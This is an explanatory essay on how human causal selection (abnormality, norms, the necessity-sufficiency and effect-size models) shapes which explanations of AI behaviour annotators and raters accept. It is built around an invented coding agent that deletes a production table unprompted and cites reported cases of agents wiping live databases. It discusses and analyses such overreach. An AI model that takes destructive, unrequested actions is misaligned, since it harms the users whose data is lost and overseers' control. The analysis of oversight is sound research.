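# How Human Judgments About Causes Affect Which Explanations of AI Behavior Are Accepted

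## What causal selection is and where AI oversight depends on it

Causal selection means picking one or a few of the many factors behind an event and treating them as its cause. Philosophers have argued about it since at least John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1980s. It matters for AI oversight because people check AI systems partly through explanations of what the systems did, and to judge an explanation, they need some view of which factors it should name.

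In an invented incident, a company's coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on its own, is working through support tickets. One ticket includes a line asking it to clear "stale" records. The company's tickets rarely include such requests. The agent matches the line to a table in the live database and deletes the table without asking anyone. It usually runs destructive commands without asking, and the company has never made a rule for or against this.

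The deletion required both the line and the habit. There would have been nothing to delete without the line, and without the habit an engineer would have seen a request for confirmation and turned it down. But if you asked someone at the company what caused the deletion, they would probably name only one of them.

Real deletions have followed a similar pattern. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live company database during a code freeze, a period when production systems are off limits. When Anthropic's Claude Code erased a website's database holding years of course data, Fortune (2026) gave the "root cause" as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The engineer, Alexey Grigorev, wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end. Both explanations can be true, although only Grigorev's is about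 a way of working rather than a one-off slip.

### Relevance comes before selection

A factor is causally relevant to an outcome if changing it would have changed the outcome, other things held suitably fixed. In an example from the philosopher James Woodward, lightning strikes a forest where dry leaves cover the ground, and the forest burns. The fire would not have happened without the lightning or without the leaves, so both are causally relevant. But people asked for the cause tend to say "the lightning". Treating some causally relevant factors as more of a cause than others is called causal selection. According to Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?*, experimenters usually measure it by asking participants how far they agree, on a seven-point scale, that a given factor caused the outcome, or by making them choose between two sentences containing "because".

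Woodward avoids the more familiar textbook example of a fire, in which oxygen is the neglected condition. Experiments by Cheng and Novick in 1991 suggested that people don't count a factor as a cause at all when it is always present. If that carries over to AI systems, people might entirely omit a trait that an agent shows in every run from their explanations, whereas they would only rate a common trait lower as a cause.

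The words "suitably fixed" are needed for cases like this one. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet her throw is plainly the cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the breaking does depend on Suzy's throw. Norms don't seem to affect this judgment. Woodward cites then-unpublished experiments by Cheng and colleagues, using simulated collisions, in which ratings were at the top of the scale for the object that got there first and at zero for the other, however often each kind of event occurred. So people can judge whether something was a cause at all without selecting among causes, and an overseer could in principle be asked to make only that judgment.

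For a long time philosophers thought the first judgment was the only one worth studying. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, noted that people may pick out the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they deem good or bad, or just the ones they want to talk about, but he went no further, writing, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." He wanted to explain what makes something one of the causes, without selecting among them. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. That account treats the lightning and the leaves equally as causes, so Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call the concept behind it "egalitarian".

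Psychologists came to study causal selection because people's choices of causes follow regular patterns, which shift predictably when an experimenter changes one detail of a story. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) added in *Cause and Norm* that these choices are useful, since the factors people single out tend to be the ones worth intervening on.

Lewis's throwaway list has aged well. Abnormality, human control and moral judgment are close to being the variables that experimenters went on to test.

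### Norms, control and structure

A statistical norm is what usually happens. Winters in Oregon are usually overcast, so a sunny one violates a statistical norm. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen, or what someone permits. The police ought to respect the rights of criminal defendants, and an officer who fails to do so violates a prescriptive norm even where such failures are common. Both examples come from *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017). An event is abnormal if it violates either kind of norm.

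In the database incident, the line in the ticket is abnormal because it is rare. The habit is statistically normal because it is usual, and prescriptively normal because it breaks no rule. If the company had told its agents to get confirmation before deleting anything, the habit would have been statistically normal but prescriptively abnormal. Hitchcock and Knobe also recognise norms of proper functioning, which apply to artifacts and to the organs of living things. These norms suit a coding agent well because people can think it is malfunctioning without thinking it did anything morally wrong.

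Researchers have not settled whether the mind combines these norms into one scale. Icard and colleagues treat normality as a single quantity because rare events and forbidden acts show the same pattern of effects on causal judgments. In the best-known experiment, people judged a professor who took a pen against the rules to be more of a cause of a shortage than an assistant who took one with permission. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers explain the effects of rare events and forbidden acts separately.

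Controllability is the degree to which someone could have changed how an event turned out. The standard example is R. G. Collingwood's, which Kronfeldner (2014) revisits in *How norms make causes*. A car with a loose high-tension cable fails to climb a hill. The cable and the hill both make a difference, since the car needs more power on a slope than on the flat. The driver names the cable as the cause because the driver can fix it but cannot flatten the hill. Collingwood concluded that people who control different things will name different causes for the same event. In the database incident, a support manager who can edit the ticket template and an engineer who can change the agent's permissions might disagree for this reason.

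Control can't fully explain which causes people select, since they readily name causes that nobody controls, such as lightning. Kronfeldner proposes that willingness to control matters more than ability. People select as causes what they want changed, and treat as background what they want to keep or don't care about. On this view, a company that values its agent's speed and doesn't want to slow it down with confirmation prompts has a motive to see the habit as background and the ticket as the cause. Kronfeldner did not test this application of her idea.

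The effect of abnormality also depends on how the factors combine. In a conjunctive structure the outcome needs all of them together, like a motion detector that goes off only when two people are in the room. In a disjunctive structure any one is enough, like a detector that goes off when at least one person is there. The database incident is conjunctive. Experiments have found three effects:

- Abnormal inflation. In a conjunctive structure, people rate a factor as more causal when it is abnormal. The rarer such lines are in tickets, the more the line should look like the cause of the deletion.
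- Supersession. Also in a conjunctive structure, people rate a factor as less causal when the other factor is abnormal. The rarity of the line should therefore pull down ratings of the habit, although nothing about the habit has changed.
- Abnormal deflation. In a disjunctive structure, people rate a factor as less causal when it is abnormal. Icard and colleagues predicted this from a formal measure of causal strength, and their two experiments then confirmed it. Suppose the ticket and a routine clean-up job had each been enough to delete the table. People should then lean towards the routine job.

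The findings listed here come from other cases, so they can only be used to predict how people would judge the database incident. For the incident as it happened, inflation and supersession should both make people more likely to name the ticket as the cause than the agent.

### Where overseers make the choice

An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's behavior or explanations, whether as an annotator, a rater, an evaluator or an investigator. Overseers rely on causal selection at two points.

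AI oversight first depends on causal selection when people label the correct explanation. Researchers often test a method for explaining models by comparing its output with explanations that people chose or wrote, which they treat as the right answers, or "human-labelled ground truth". Suppose an annotator reads the log of the deletion and marks the line in the ticket as the explanation. A method that reports that line will score as right and one that reports the agent's habit will score as wrong, although the table would still exist if either factor had been absent.

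The second point comes when people rate a self-explanation, which is a model's own account of why it gave an output or took an action. The agent might produce "I deleted the table because the ticket asked me to clear stale records" or "I run destructive commands without checking, and this ticket led to one." If raters select causes as participants in the experiments do, they will prefer the first.

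These are also the two usual ways to score how convincing a model's account is. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that most studies either collect human ratings or compare the model's explanation with a human one. They object that a single human reference hides real variation, because annotators with different backgrounds explain the same decision differently. Causal selection would create a further problem, because annotators might agree with each other and still all leave out the same factor.

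An AI's explanation of its own conduct can be selective, and a person may select different causes for the same event. In April 2026, an agent running Claude wiped a startup's database. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent generated a text, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, stating that it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive action that nobody asked for. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder put more weight on the surrounding systems, where one call could erase the data and its backups with no confirmation step.

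In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), building on earlier writers, insisted on separating plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's behavior. An explanation can have either without the other, and they think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast, and takes the explanation to be how the model reached its answer.

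They concluded that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rejected labels supplied by people, because such labels reflect ideas about what the model *should* do. That leaves tests on the model itself, such as intervention tests, in which a researcher changes a factor and checks whether the behavior changes.

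Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys the social science of explanation and argues that AI researchers should build on how people actually explain things to each other. Miller also argues that people almost never want the complete cause of an event and instead expect one or two causes. This position conflicts less with Jacovi and Goldberg's than it seems to, because Miller is mostly concerned with explanations that an ordinary user can understand, while Jacovi and Goldberg are concerned with finding out whether an explanation is accurate. Problems arise when a single human judgment is used for both purposes, as when raters' approval is treated as a substitute for checking the model.

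Neither term neatly fits the database incident, because both of the agent's possible sentences would be true. An account that names only the ticket is accurate but incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for this in a way, since they regard every explanation as an approximation that loses some information and want to grade faithfulness by degrees. Causal selection affects which information is lost.

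### When selection is a bias

An explanation isn't faulty just because it leaves out some causes. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a student who has failed a test. The student would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had suddenly weakened, or if the student had drunk less the night before. Only the last of these is worth considering. A complete list of the causally relevant factors behind a deleted table would be about as unhelpful as a list of everything that could have kept the student from failing.

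Miller calls all causal selection "biased", meaning that cognitive habits shape it. A narrower sense is more useful for oversight, in which selection is biased when the cause people select differs from the cause that matters for the overseer's purpose, such as predicting or preventing the behavior. Whether a choice is biased therefore depends on what the overseer wants to know. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses of explanations, including improving one's own understanding of how something works, checking or correcting someone else's understanding, and assigning blame. A single choice of cause may not serve all of these uses.

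If a manager asks why the table disappeared on Tuesday and not on Monday, the line in the ticket is the right answer, because the habit was there on both days. Selecting the abnormal factor here involves no bias.

Suppose an engineer wants to stop it from happening again. Hitchcock and Knobe would expect the abnormal factor to be a good target here too. They describe a reviewer who rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times a page. An author could prevent such rejections by finding a more reasonable reviewer or by writing papers that rarely use "and". The first remedy works for papers in general, while the second helps only with this reviewer. They therefore argue that it is more useful to change the abnormal factor than the normal ones.

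The database incident doesn't fit the pattern because the rare line is only one of many possible triggers. Others include a request to "reset" a customer's account or an ambiguous file name. Each is rare, but the habit turns any of them into a deletion. In Woodward's medical example, a weakened immune system does not kill by itself, but it often does in combination with any one of many infections. Treating one infection leaves the patient exposed to the rest. Similarly, rewording the ticket template removes one trigger, while a confirmation step guards against all of them. An engineer who settles on the ticket as the cause has selected as people normally do, but has picked the worse target to fix. Knowing about the habit is also far more useful for prediction than knowing the wording of one ticket, for example when deciding whether to give the agent access to another database.

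Hitchcock and Knobe concede that the ordinary criteria will not always identify the best intervention, and claim only that they generally lead people towards good ones. Woodward goes a little further, arguing that, given plausible goals, people make some selective judgments they shouldn't and fail to make others they should. For AI oversight, the open question is how often the ordinary choice differs from the useful one.

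### Which steps rest on experiments

Experiments provide solid support for the first step, showing abnormal inflation for both rare events and forbidden acts. The effect of rarity also appears when participants watch animated balls collide, with no one to blame. Researchers still disagree about why abnormal inflation happens. Icard and colleagues think it comes from how people reason about alternatives to what happened, while others attribute it to the conventions of conversation, a motive to blame, or participants interpreting questions about cause as questions about responsibility.

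The evidence on control is somewhat less direct, because much of it concerns how people imagine things turning out differently, which is close to judging what caused an outcome but not the same. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) gave participants stories with a bad outcome in which only one of two contributing events was controllable, and participants more often imagined undoing the controllable one.

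Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies in which people often found a model's self-explanations persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Neither result shows that abnormality made the explanations persuasive.

It is mostly an inference that annotators and raters select causes of AI behavior the way experimental participants select causes in short stories. One reason to expect this is de Graaf and Malle's argument, reported by Miller, that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the kind of explanations they use for human behavior. One reason to doubt it is that annotators may work from written guidelines and see hundreds of cases, whereas participants in these experiments typically read a few paragraphs about pens or dice. The claim that training on these labels and ratings then leads models to offer the explanations people favour is a further inference,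 and it is uncertain partly because it depends on the first. To test the labelling step directly, researchers could keep the agent's behavior the same, vary only how often tickets contain such a line, and see whether annotators change the label.

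## Formal models of how people choose a cause

Some researchers have modeled causal selection with formulas that take a description of an event and give each factor a score, which predicts how strongly people will see it as a cause. For the invented database incident, such a formula predicts how ratings of the ticket line and the agent's habit will change as the line gets rarer.

This section describes two formal models of how people choose a cause. Both assume that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently. The models differ in which alternatives people imagine and how people use them. Researchers have tested both on games, stories and animations, but not on explanations of AI behavior.

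### The necessity-sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues built their model from two old ideas, necessity and sufficiency. A factor is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it is enough to bring the outcome about. The model assesses necessity only in the actual circumstances, however unlikely those were. For sufficiency, the factor should still bring about the outcome when the circumstances are somewhat different.

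To judge whether C caused E, a person imagines the situation again, sometimes with C and sometimes without it:

1. If C is absent this time, keep everything else as it was and check whether E fails to happen. If it does fail, C passes.
2. If C is present, let the other factors vary as they normally would and check whether E happens. If it does, C passes.

C's causal strength is the share of these checks it passes in the long run. If P(C) is how often people imagine C as present, then

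strength of C = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Take a conjunctive structure, where E needs both C and another factor A, and both occurred. Removing C while leaving A in place prevents E, so C's necessity is 1. Adding C produces E only when A is also there, so C's sufficiency is P(A). This gives

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A)

which is the same as 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)). As long as A isn't certain, raising P(C) lowers the score, so a rarer C gets a higher one. That is abnormal inflation. Lowering P(A) also lowers C's score, which is supersession. Intuitively, when C is rare, people mostly imagine the situation without it and notice that the outcome needed it. When C is common, they mostly imagine it present and notice that it often isn't enough.

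In a disjunctive structure, A still produces E when C is removed, so C's necessity is 0. C is enough by itself to produce E, so its sufficiency is 1. The strength of C therefore equals P(C), which implies abnormal deflation. Because P(A) does not appear in this result, the normality of A should not affect how people rate C.

Older measures of causal strength do not give this pattern. One measure subtracts the overall probability of E from the probability of E given C. For a conjunctive structure, the result is (1 − P(C)) × P(A), which gives inflation and supersession. For a disjunctive structure, it is (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(A)), so C is still more of a cause when it is rarer, but experiments find the opposite. Another measure compares the probability of E with and without C. In a conjunctive structure the difference is P(A), so the rarity of C has no effect. Icard and colleagues don't consider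 this a flaw in the older measures, since many of them were designed for other purposes, such as measuring how strongly one type of event tends to produce another.

The least obvious part of the formula is its weights, which emphasise necessity more when the cause is rare. Woodward compares the formula with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "probability of necessity and sufficiency", which gives necessity more weight when the cause and the effect are common. Pearl's weights don't produce deflation, so the experiments favour the formula's weights. But Woodward asks why it makes sense for people to combine the two ideas this way, since Pearl's measure is the one that captures the probability of being both necessary and sufficient. Icard and colleagues mostly answer that their procedure would be natural and simple for a mind to carry out.

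In this model, P(C) stands for how readily people imagine C, so it isn't strictly a probability. Icard and colleagues assume that people imagine both rare events and forbidden acts less readily, which lets one formula cover both kinds of norm. If the company had banned unconfirmed deletions, the habit's P(C) would drop even if the agent kept deleting things just as often. The model doesn't specify by how much. Icard and colleagues didn't directly test whether people sample alternatives. If people don't, the formula could still hold with P(C) read as some other measure of normality.

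### The counterfactual effect size model

Quillien and Lucas (2023) change both parts of this account in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*. In their running example, Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins if both balls are coloured. The first box has one green ball and nine black ones, and the second has four blue and six black. She draws green and blue, and wins. If people imagined alternatives purely by how likely they are, they would most often imagine her drawing two black balls, which seems odd when she actually drew two coloured ones.

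Earlier work by Lucas and Kemp on "what if" questions suggested that people imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what happened. Quillien and Lucas apply the same rule to causal judgment:

SP(x) = s·δ(x) + (1 − s)·Pr(x)

SP(x), the sampling propensity, is how often people imagine a factor taking the value x. Pr(x) is the probability of x, and δ(x) is 1 if x actually happened and 0 otherwise. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the probability that people keep a given factor's actual value when they imagine an alternative. Otherwise, they draw a new value for it according to Pr. With s = 0.5, Alice would draw the green ball in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the alternatives people imagine, although her actual chance of drawing it was 10%.

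People then judge how strongly C and E go together across the imagined alternatives. The model calculates this by changing C in each one, averaging the effect on E, and scaling the result by how much C and E vary, as in a standardised effect size. If E doesn't influence C and nothing influences both, the result is the correlation between C and E.

For two independent factors, the correlation has a short formula. In a conjunctive structure it is the square root of

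P(A) × (1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A)P(C))

with sampling propensities in place of ordinary probabilities. This falls as C gets more common and rises as A gets more common, so inflation and supersession both follow. The rarer factor is the bottleneck: across the imagined cases, the outcome mostly happens when that factor is there and fails when it isn't.

In a disjunctive structure, the correlation is the square root of P(C) × (1 − P(A)) / P(E). It rises with P(C), a pattern called deflation. It falls as A becomes more common, whereas the necessity-sufficiency model predicts that A's probability has no effect. Quillien and Lucas reanalysed data from a drawing game by Morris and colleagues, in which people gave a factor more credit when the alternative was unlikely, as the correlation predicts.

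The formula for SP(x) covers only probability and closeness to what happened, so it doesn't yet account for whether an act is forbidden. Quillien and Lucas point to separate evidence that people more readily imagine proper conduct in place of a norm violation than the reverse. They expect prescriptive norms to affect causal judgment in this way, but they didn't include this effect in the model.

### The database incident in numbers

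Suppose the line about clearing "stale" records appears in 10% of tickets, and the agent runs destructive commands without asking 90% of the time. Both the incident and these figures are made up for illustration. The ranking of the scores and the rough size of the gap between them matter more than the decimals, because the scores don't predict ratings on a seven-point scale.

In the necessity-sufficiency model, the line scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the habit scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

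Quillien and Lucas found that the effect size model fitted their experiments best with s = 0.73. At that value, people would imagine the line in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 75.7% of alternatives, and the agent's habit of acting without asking in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 97.3%. The correlation with the deletion is then about 0.95 for the line and 0.28 for the habit.

Suppose instead that the line and a routine clean-up job could each have deleted the table alone, and that the job runs nine times in ten. The order reverses in both models. The table of scores includes this version and a third, which is explained below it.

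| Version of the incident | Factor | Necessity-sufficiency model | Effect size model, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line and habit both needed | Ticket line | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | Habit | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Line or clean-up job enough | Ticket line | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| | Clean-up job | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Both needed, but a second line could also trigger the habit | Ticket line | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| | Habit | 0.27 | 0.28 |

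In the third version, a second line, such as a request to "reset" a customer's account, would also lead the agent to delete the table. It too appears in one ticket in ten, independently of the first line, but it wasn't in this ticket. The first line's necessity-sufficiency score stays at 0.99. Its necessity is still 1, because we keep the second line absent, as it was, when checking necessity. The habit's sufficiency rises from 0.1 to 0.19, the chance that a ticket contains at least one of the two lines, so the habit's score becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.27.

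The scores barely change, but removing the line and removing the habit now have different effects. The agent now deletes the table on 0.9 × 0.19 = 17.1% of tickets. Removing the line that set off this incident cuts that to 9%, while removing the habit cuts it to zero. With only one possible line, removing either factor would have stopped the deletions.

The mismatch grows as triggers are added, up to a large number of them. With ten such lines, and only one of them in the ticket, the habit scores about 0.69 and the line still scores 0.99. Removing that one line would reduce deletions only from 58.6% of tickets to 55.1%. So if overseers choose causes as the necessity-sufficiency model predicts, they will keep naming the trigger even when there are so many triggers that fixing just that one isn't worthwhile.

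The models also help design the labelling experiment that the psychology calls for, which changes only how often the line appears. Suppose the line appeared in half of all tickets instead of a tenth. In the necessity-sufficiency model, the line's score would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, while the habit's would rise from 0.19 to 0.55. In the effect size model, the line's score would also fall, from 0.95 to 0.91, but the habit's would rise less, from 0.28 to 0.38. A researcher who asked annotators only about the line could easily miss the effect, and one who made them pick a single cause might see no change. Asking for a rating of each cause would be better.

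All these calculations assume that people have thought of both factors. Quillien and Lucas point out that nobody can imagine changes to everything. Someone wondering why their houseplants died doesn't consider that the Pope could have watered them. An annotator who reads only the log of the deletion may never consider that the agent's habit could have been different, in which case the habit gets no score at all, rather than a low one.

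### How well the models fit

The models usually make similar predictions for simple structures with two causes, and Quillien and Lucas found that the existing data could not clearly distinguish between them. They therefore ran new experiments with more complicated games.

The first experiment used four urns. Two held one coloured ball out of ten and two held nine out of ten, and a player needed at least three coloured balls to win. Participants saw someone draw four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. When necessity is 0, the necessity-sufficiency model gives higher scores to the likely draws. The 37 participants gave more credit to the unlikely draws, as the effect size model predicts. On a nine-point scale, they rated the unlikely draws 6.45 on average and the likely ones 5.35. An AI incident could have the same structure if, for example, four safeguards failed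 and any three failures would have been enough to cause it.

The next experiment had three urns of 20 balls, with 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls, and a player needed two coloured balls. When the player drew a coloured ball from all three urns, participants gave the most credit to the urn with 10. When the player drew a black ball from the urn with 19 and coloured balls from the other two, they gave the most credit to the urn with 1. The odds were the same both times, so only what actually happened can explain the switch. Across the five average ratings, the effect size model correlated with people's judgments at 0.99 and the necessity-sufficiency model at 0.67. Setting s to zero, which removes the influence of what actually happened, lowered the effect size model's correlation to 0.25.

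Woodward thinks there is a simpler explanation that doesn't need s, in which people find the most probable combination of draws that would have won and choose the less probable draw in it as the cause. When all three balls drawn are coloured, the most probable combination is the middle and easiest urns, so people choose the middle one. When the ball from the easiest urn is black, that draw can't be a cause of winning, so people choose between the other two urns and pick the hardest because it is less probable.

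Woodward's rule works for the three-urn game but seems to fail for Quillien and Lucas's next one, to which Woodward doesn't apply it. To win that game, a player needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball. The orange ball came from an urn where 95% were orange, and purple balls could come from either of two urns, where 90% and 5% were purple. When the player drew all three, Woodward's rule would select the draw from the 90% purple urn, but participants gave the orange draw more credit, 7.44 against 6.17. The player could have won with only one of the two purple balls, so the orange ball mattered more. People do seem to consider how close the alternatives are.

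That experiment also gave the necessity-sufficiency model its best result, a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the effect size model. In a final experiment, with a pinball-like game, the effect size model again did better, at 0.91 compared with 0.81. Participants' ratings depended slightly on which way a flipper usually pointed even when the ball never reached it, which the necessity-sufficiency model did not predict. The effect size model did better overall, but not in every experiment. Some of these correlations rest on only five averages, and Quillien and Lucas tested only one way of defining necessity and sufficiency, though Icard and colleagues had left those definitions open.

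All of these games have fixed rules and causes that act directly on the outcome, so they are simpler than real incidents. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to everyday reasoning. They taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually, but not always, causes B, and either B or C can cause D. Each student then made 56 judgments, 11 of them about how far one hormone was the reason D was present or absent.

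Rehder and colleagues compared four accounts of how people imagine alternatives. They paired each account with the correlation rule for picking causes, so the experiment didn't test the necessity-sufficiency model. The account based on Quillien and Lucas's work tied for best with a new one, in which people start from what happened and take a limited number of random steps away from it. Both accounts' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average judgments about causes, but the typical correlation for individual students was 0.73. None of the four captured the full range of judgments.

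When all four hormones were present, students gave more causal credit than the models predicted, especially to A, which affects D only through B. A decision made while training an agent is also an indirect cause, because it affects behavior through the agent's habits. If the result carries over to AI, people may be somewhat more willing to name training decisions as causes than the models suggest.

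The students also differed widely in how much weight they gave to what actually happened. The median s was 0.26, far below 0.73, and a model that ignores the actual event best described about a fifth of the students. The lower median hardly matters for the database incident, because s = 0.26 still gives about 0.94 for the line and 0.19 for the habit. But because students varied so much, the models predict the average judgment of a group of annotators better than the judgment of any one of them.

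### What selection is for

A formula can match people's choices without explaining why anyone would want to choose causes that way. Woodward considers three possible purposes.

The first is to find factors that combine necessity with sufficiency. It is plausible to want both in a cause, but this again raises the question of why people weight them as they do.

Another possibility is that people select the best point of intervention as the cause. Someone who wants to start a fire in a forest full of dry leaves should bring a match, because the leaves will be there anyway. Removing either the match or the leaves would prevent the fire, so the match is the better target for starting a fire and no worse for preventing one. In a disjunctive structure, such as two diseases that can each kill on their own, preventing the more common disease saves more lives, which fits deflation. The effect of norms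 also fits, since the obvious remedy when someone breaks a rule is to get that person to follow it.

This reasoning works for the original database incident. An engineer who wants to reproduce the failure should send the agent a ticket with the line in it, since the habit is nearly always there. Removing either the line or the habit would prevent the failure. Once a second line can also trigger the habit, adding the original line is still the best way to reproduce the failure, but removing the habit is the best way to prevent it. On this account, people would be picking the cause that helps with debugging, even when they are supposed to be making the agent safer.

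The third purpose is attribution, an idea Woodward credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng. If either of two diseases could explain a patient's symptoms and you don't know which one is present, the more common one is the better bet. People may treat disjunctive structures this way even after an experimenter has told them that both causes were present. For conjunctive structures, people must also ask why the outcome doesn't happen on other occasions. In the original incident, 91% of tickets do no damage. The line is missing from about 99% of those tickets, while the agent would have stopped to ask on only about 11% of them. The missing line is the usual reason that no damage occurs, so the line's presence stands out when damage does occur.

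In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) argue that the effects of norms on causal judgment follow from a formal theory of how people use explanations in conversation to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Icard's 2017 model was meant to explain the same effects without appealing to conversation. If the newer account is right, the choice of cause should depend on what the listener needs to know, and an overseer could get a better explanation by saying what they need it for.

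Woodward also discusses cases where people's choices fit these purposes badly. In animations by Gerstenberg and Icard, two balls both have to get past blockers to push a third ball through a gate. When both balls were blocked, either blocking was enough to make the third ball miss. The necessity-sufficiency model therefore predicts that people will name the ball that usually gets blocked, and so does the intervention account if the aim is to change the outcome. Participants chose each ball half the time. Woodward suggests that they may have been thinking about how to make the third ball miss again, which blocking either ball would achieve. The intervention account can then explain the result, but only by changing the assumed goal to fit it.

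People also select lightning as a cause although nobody can control it, which is a different problem for the idea that they select the best intervention. If they did, effort should matter as well as frequency. Woodward would like to see experiments that separate the two, since a lit match, for example, is both rare and easy to control. For an AI system, considering effort could make people more likely to select the trigger. A company can reword a ticket template in minutes, whereas a habit that comes from training may be hard to remove, though in the database incident a confirmation step would block it with little effort.

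Woodward's clearest case is a patient with a weakened immune system. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts that people will name the particular infection as the cause, because it is rarer than the immune weakness that led to it. Woodward expects doctors to do the same on death certificates. Public health researchers would be more likely to name the malnutrition that weakened the patient. Woodward agrees with them for reasons of prevention, and he thinks people should change how they select causes in such cases. He knows of no experiments that test which cause people would choose.

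## Experiments on norms and abnormality

Most experiments on causal selection use short stories in which two people or two events contribute to an outcome. The experiments in this section don't involve AI systems, so claims here about annotators or coding agents are predictions.

The story of the professor and the pen comes from a 2008 study by Knobe and Fraser. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. The administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take one. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

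Participants rated how far they agreed that each person caused the problem. McDonald recounts in *Norms in Actual Causation* that they overwhelmingly agreed about the professor but not about the assistant. The professor's act was forbidden but not rare, since professors usually take pens too. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe confirmed in 2015 that the rule matters. Participants were less inclined to call the professor the cause when the story also allowed professors to take pens. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) note in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* that even five-year-olds show the effect when they hear a child-friendly version.

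### How large the effects are

Icard and colleagues tested deflation with stories about two characters, Suzy and Billy. Suzy always followed the rules, while Billy broke one in some versions. Each participant read one version of one of four stories and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment replaced the rules with probabilities, making an event either likely or unlikely. The researchers excluded people who failed questions about the story, leaving 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

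In *Causal Supersession*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues instead asked about the factor that stayed the same. In their motion-detector story, 231 participants rated the causal role of Suzy, who came to the office at nine as she was supposed to. The experimenters varied whether Billy had permission to be there. In another story, Alex plays a game with a coin and two dice. The 107 participants rated the causal role of the coin flip, which always had even odds. The experimenters made the dice roll that Alex needed either very likely (more than 2) or very unlikely (more than 11). Their journal article, *Causal superseding* (2015), reports four experiments on the same effect.

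| Factor that varied | Factor people rated | Structure | Rating when the varied factor was normal | Rating when it was abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billy's act (rule) | Billy | Conjunctive | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| | | Disjunctive | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| An event (likelihood) | The same event | Conjunctive | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| | | Disjunctive | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Billy's act (rule) | Suzy | Conjunctive | 4.11 | 2.46 |
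| | | Disjunctive | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| The dice roll (likelihood) | The coin flip | Conjunctive | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| | | Disjunctive | 4.27 | 4.46 |

These shifts are large for a seven-point scale. Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating by more than two points when the outcome needed both people, while an unlikely event was rated one point higher than a likely one. Gill and colleagues take this as a sign that, in stories, rarity has a much weaker effect than rule-breaking. But the unlikely dice roll lowered the coin's rating by 2.3 points, more than Billy's forbidden visit lowered Suzy's, so rarity isn't weaker in every story.

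Participants also found likelihoods harder to understand than rules. In Icard and colleagues' experiment on likelihood, 110 of the 480 people recruited failed a check question, compared with 54 of 480 in the experiment on rules. An annotator reading a log would have even more difficulty, because nobody tells them how often a given line appears in tickets. They would have to know the tickets well or guess.

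In one of the four stories about rules, someone violates company policy and the outcome is that information is deleted from a network. This story is about as close as these experiments come to the database incident, except that a person breaks the rule.

Kominsky and colleagues describe a legal counterpart to supersession. In *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 case, the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child got hurt. The court found that because the mother and aunt were negligent, the seller was not the cause of the injury. The seller's conduct would have been the same if the two women had locked the gunpowder away. A company that sells a coding agent prone to risky actions could likewise avoid being judged the cause of harm when a customer is careless.

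The pattern also appears in judgments about physical objects. In Gerstenberg and Icard's 2020 animations of colliding balls, one ball got through its gate 80% of the time and the other only 20%. People tended to pick the 20% ball as the cause when the outcome needed both balls, and the 80% ball when either was enough.

### When the rule and the usual behavior disagree

Both acts in the original pen story were common. Roxborough and Cumby (2009) changed the story so that one person broke a rule and the other did something unusual. Assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors always took them against the rules. If only frequency mattered, people would have named the assistant as the cause, because the assistant's act was unusual. Icard and colleagues report that participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

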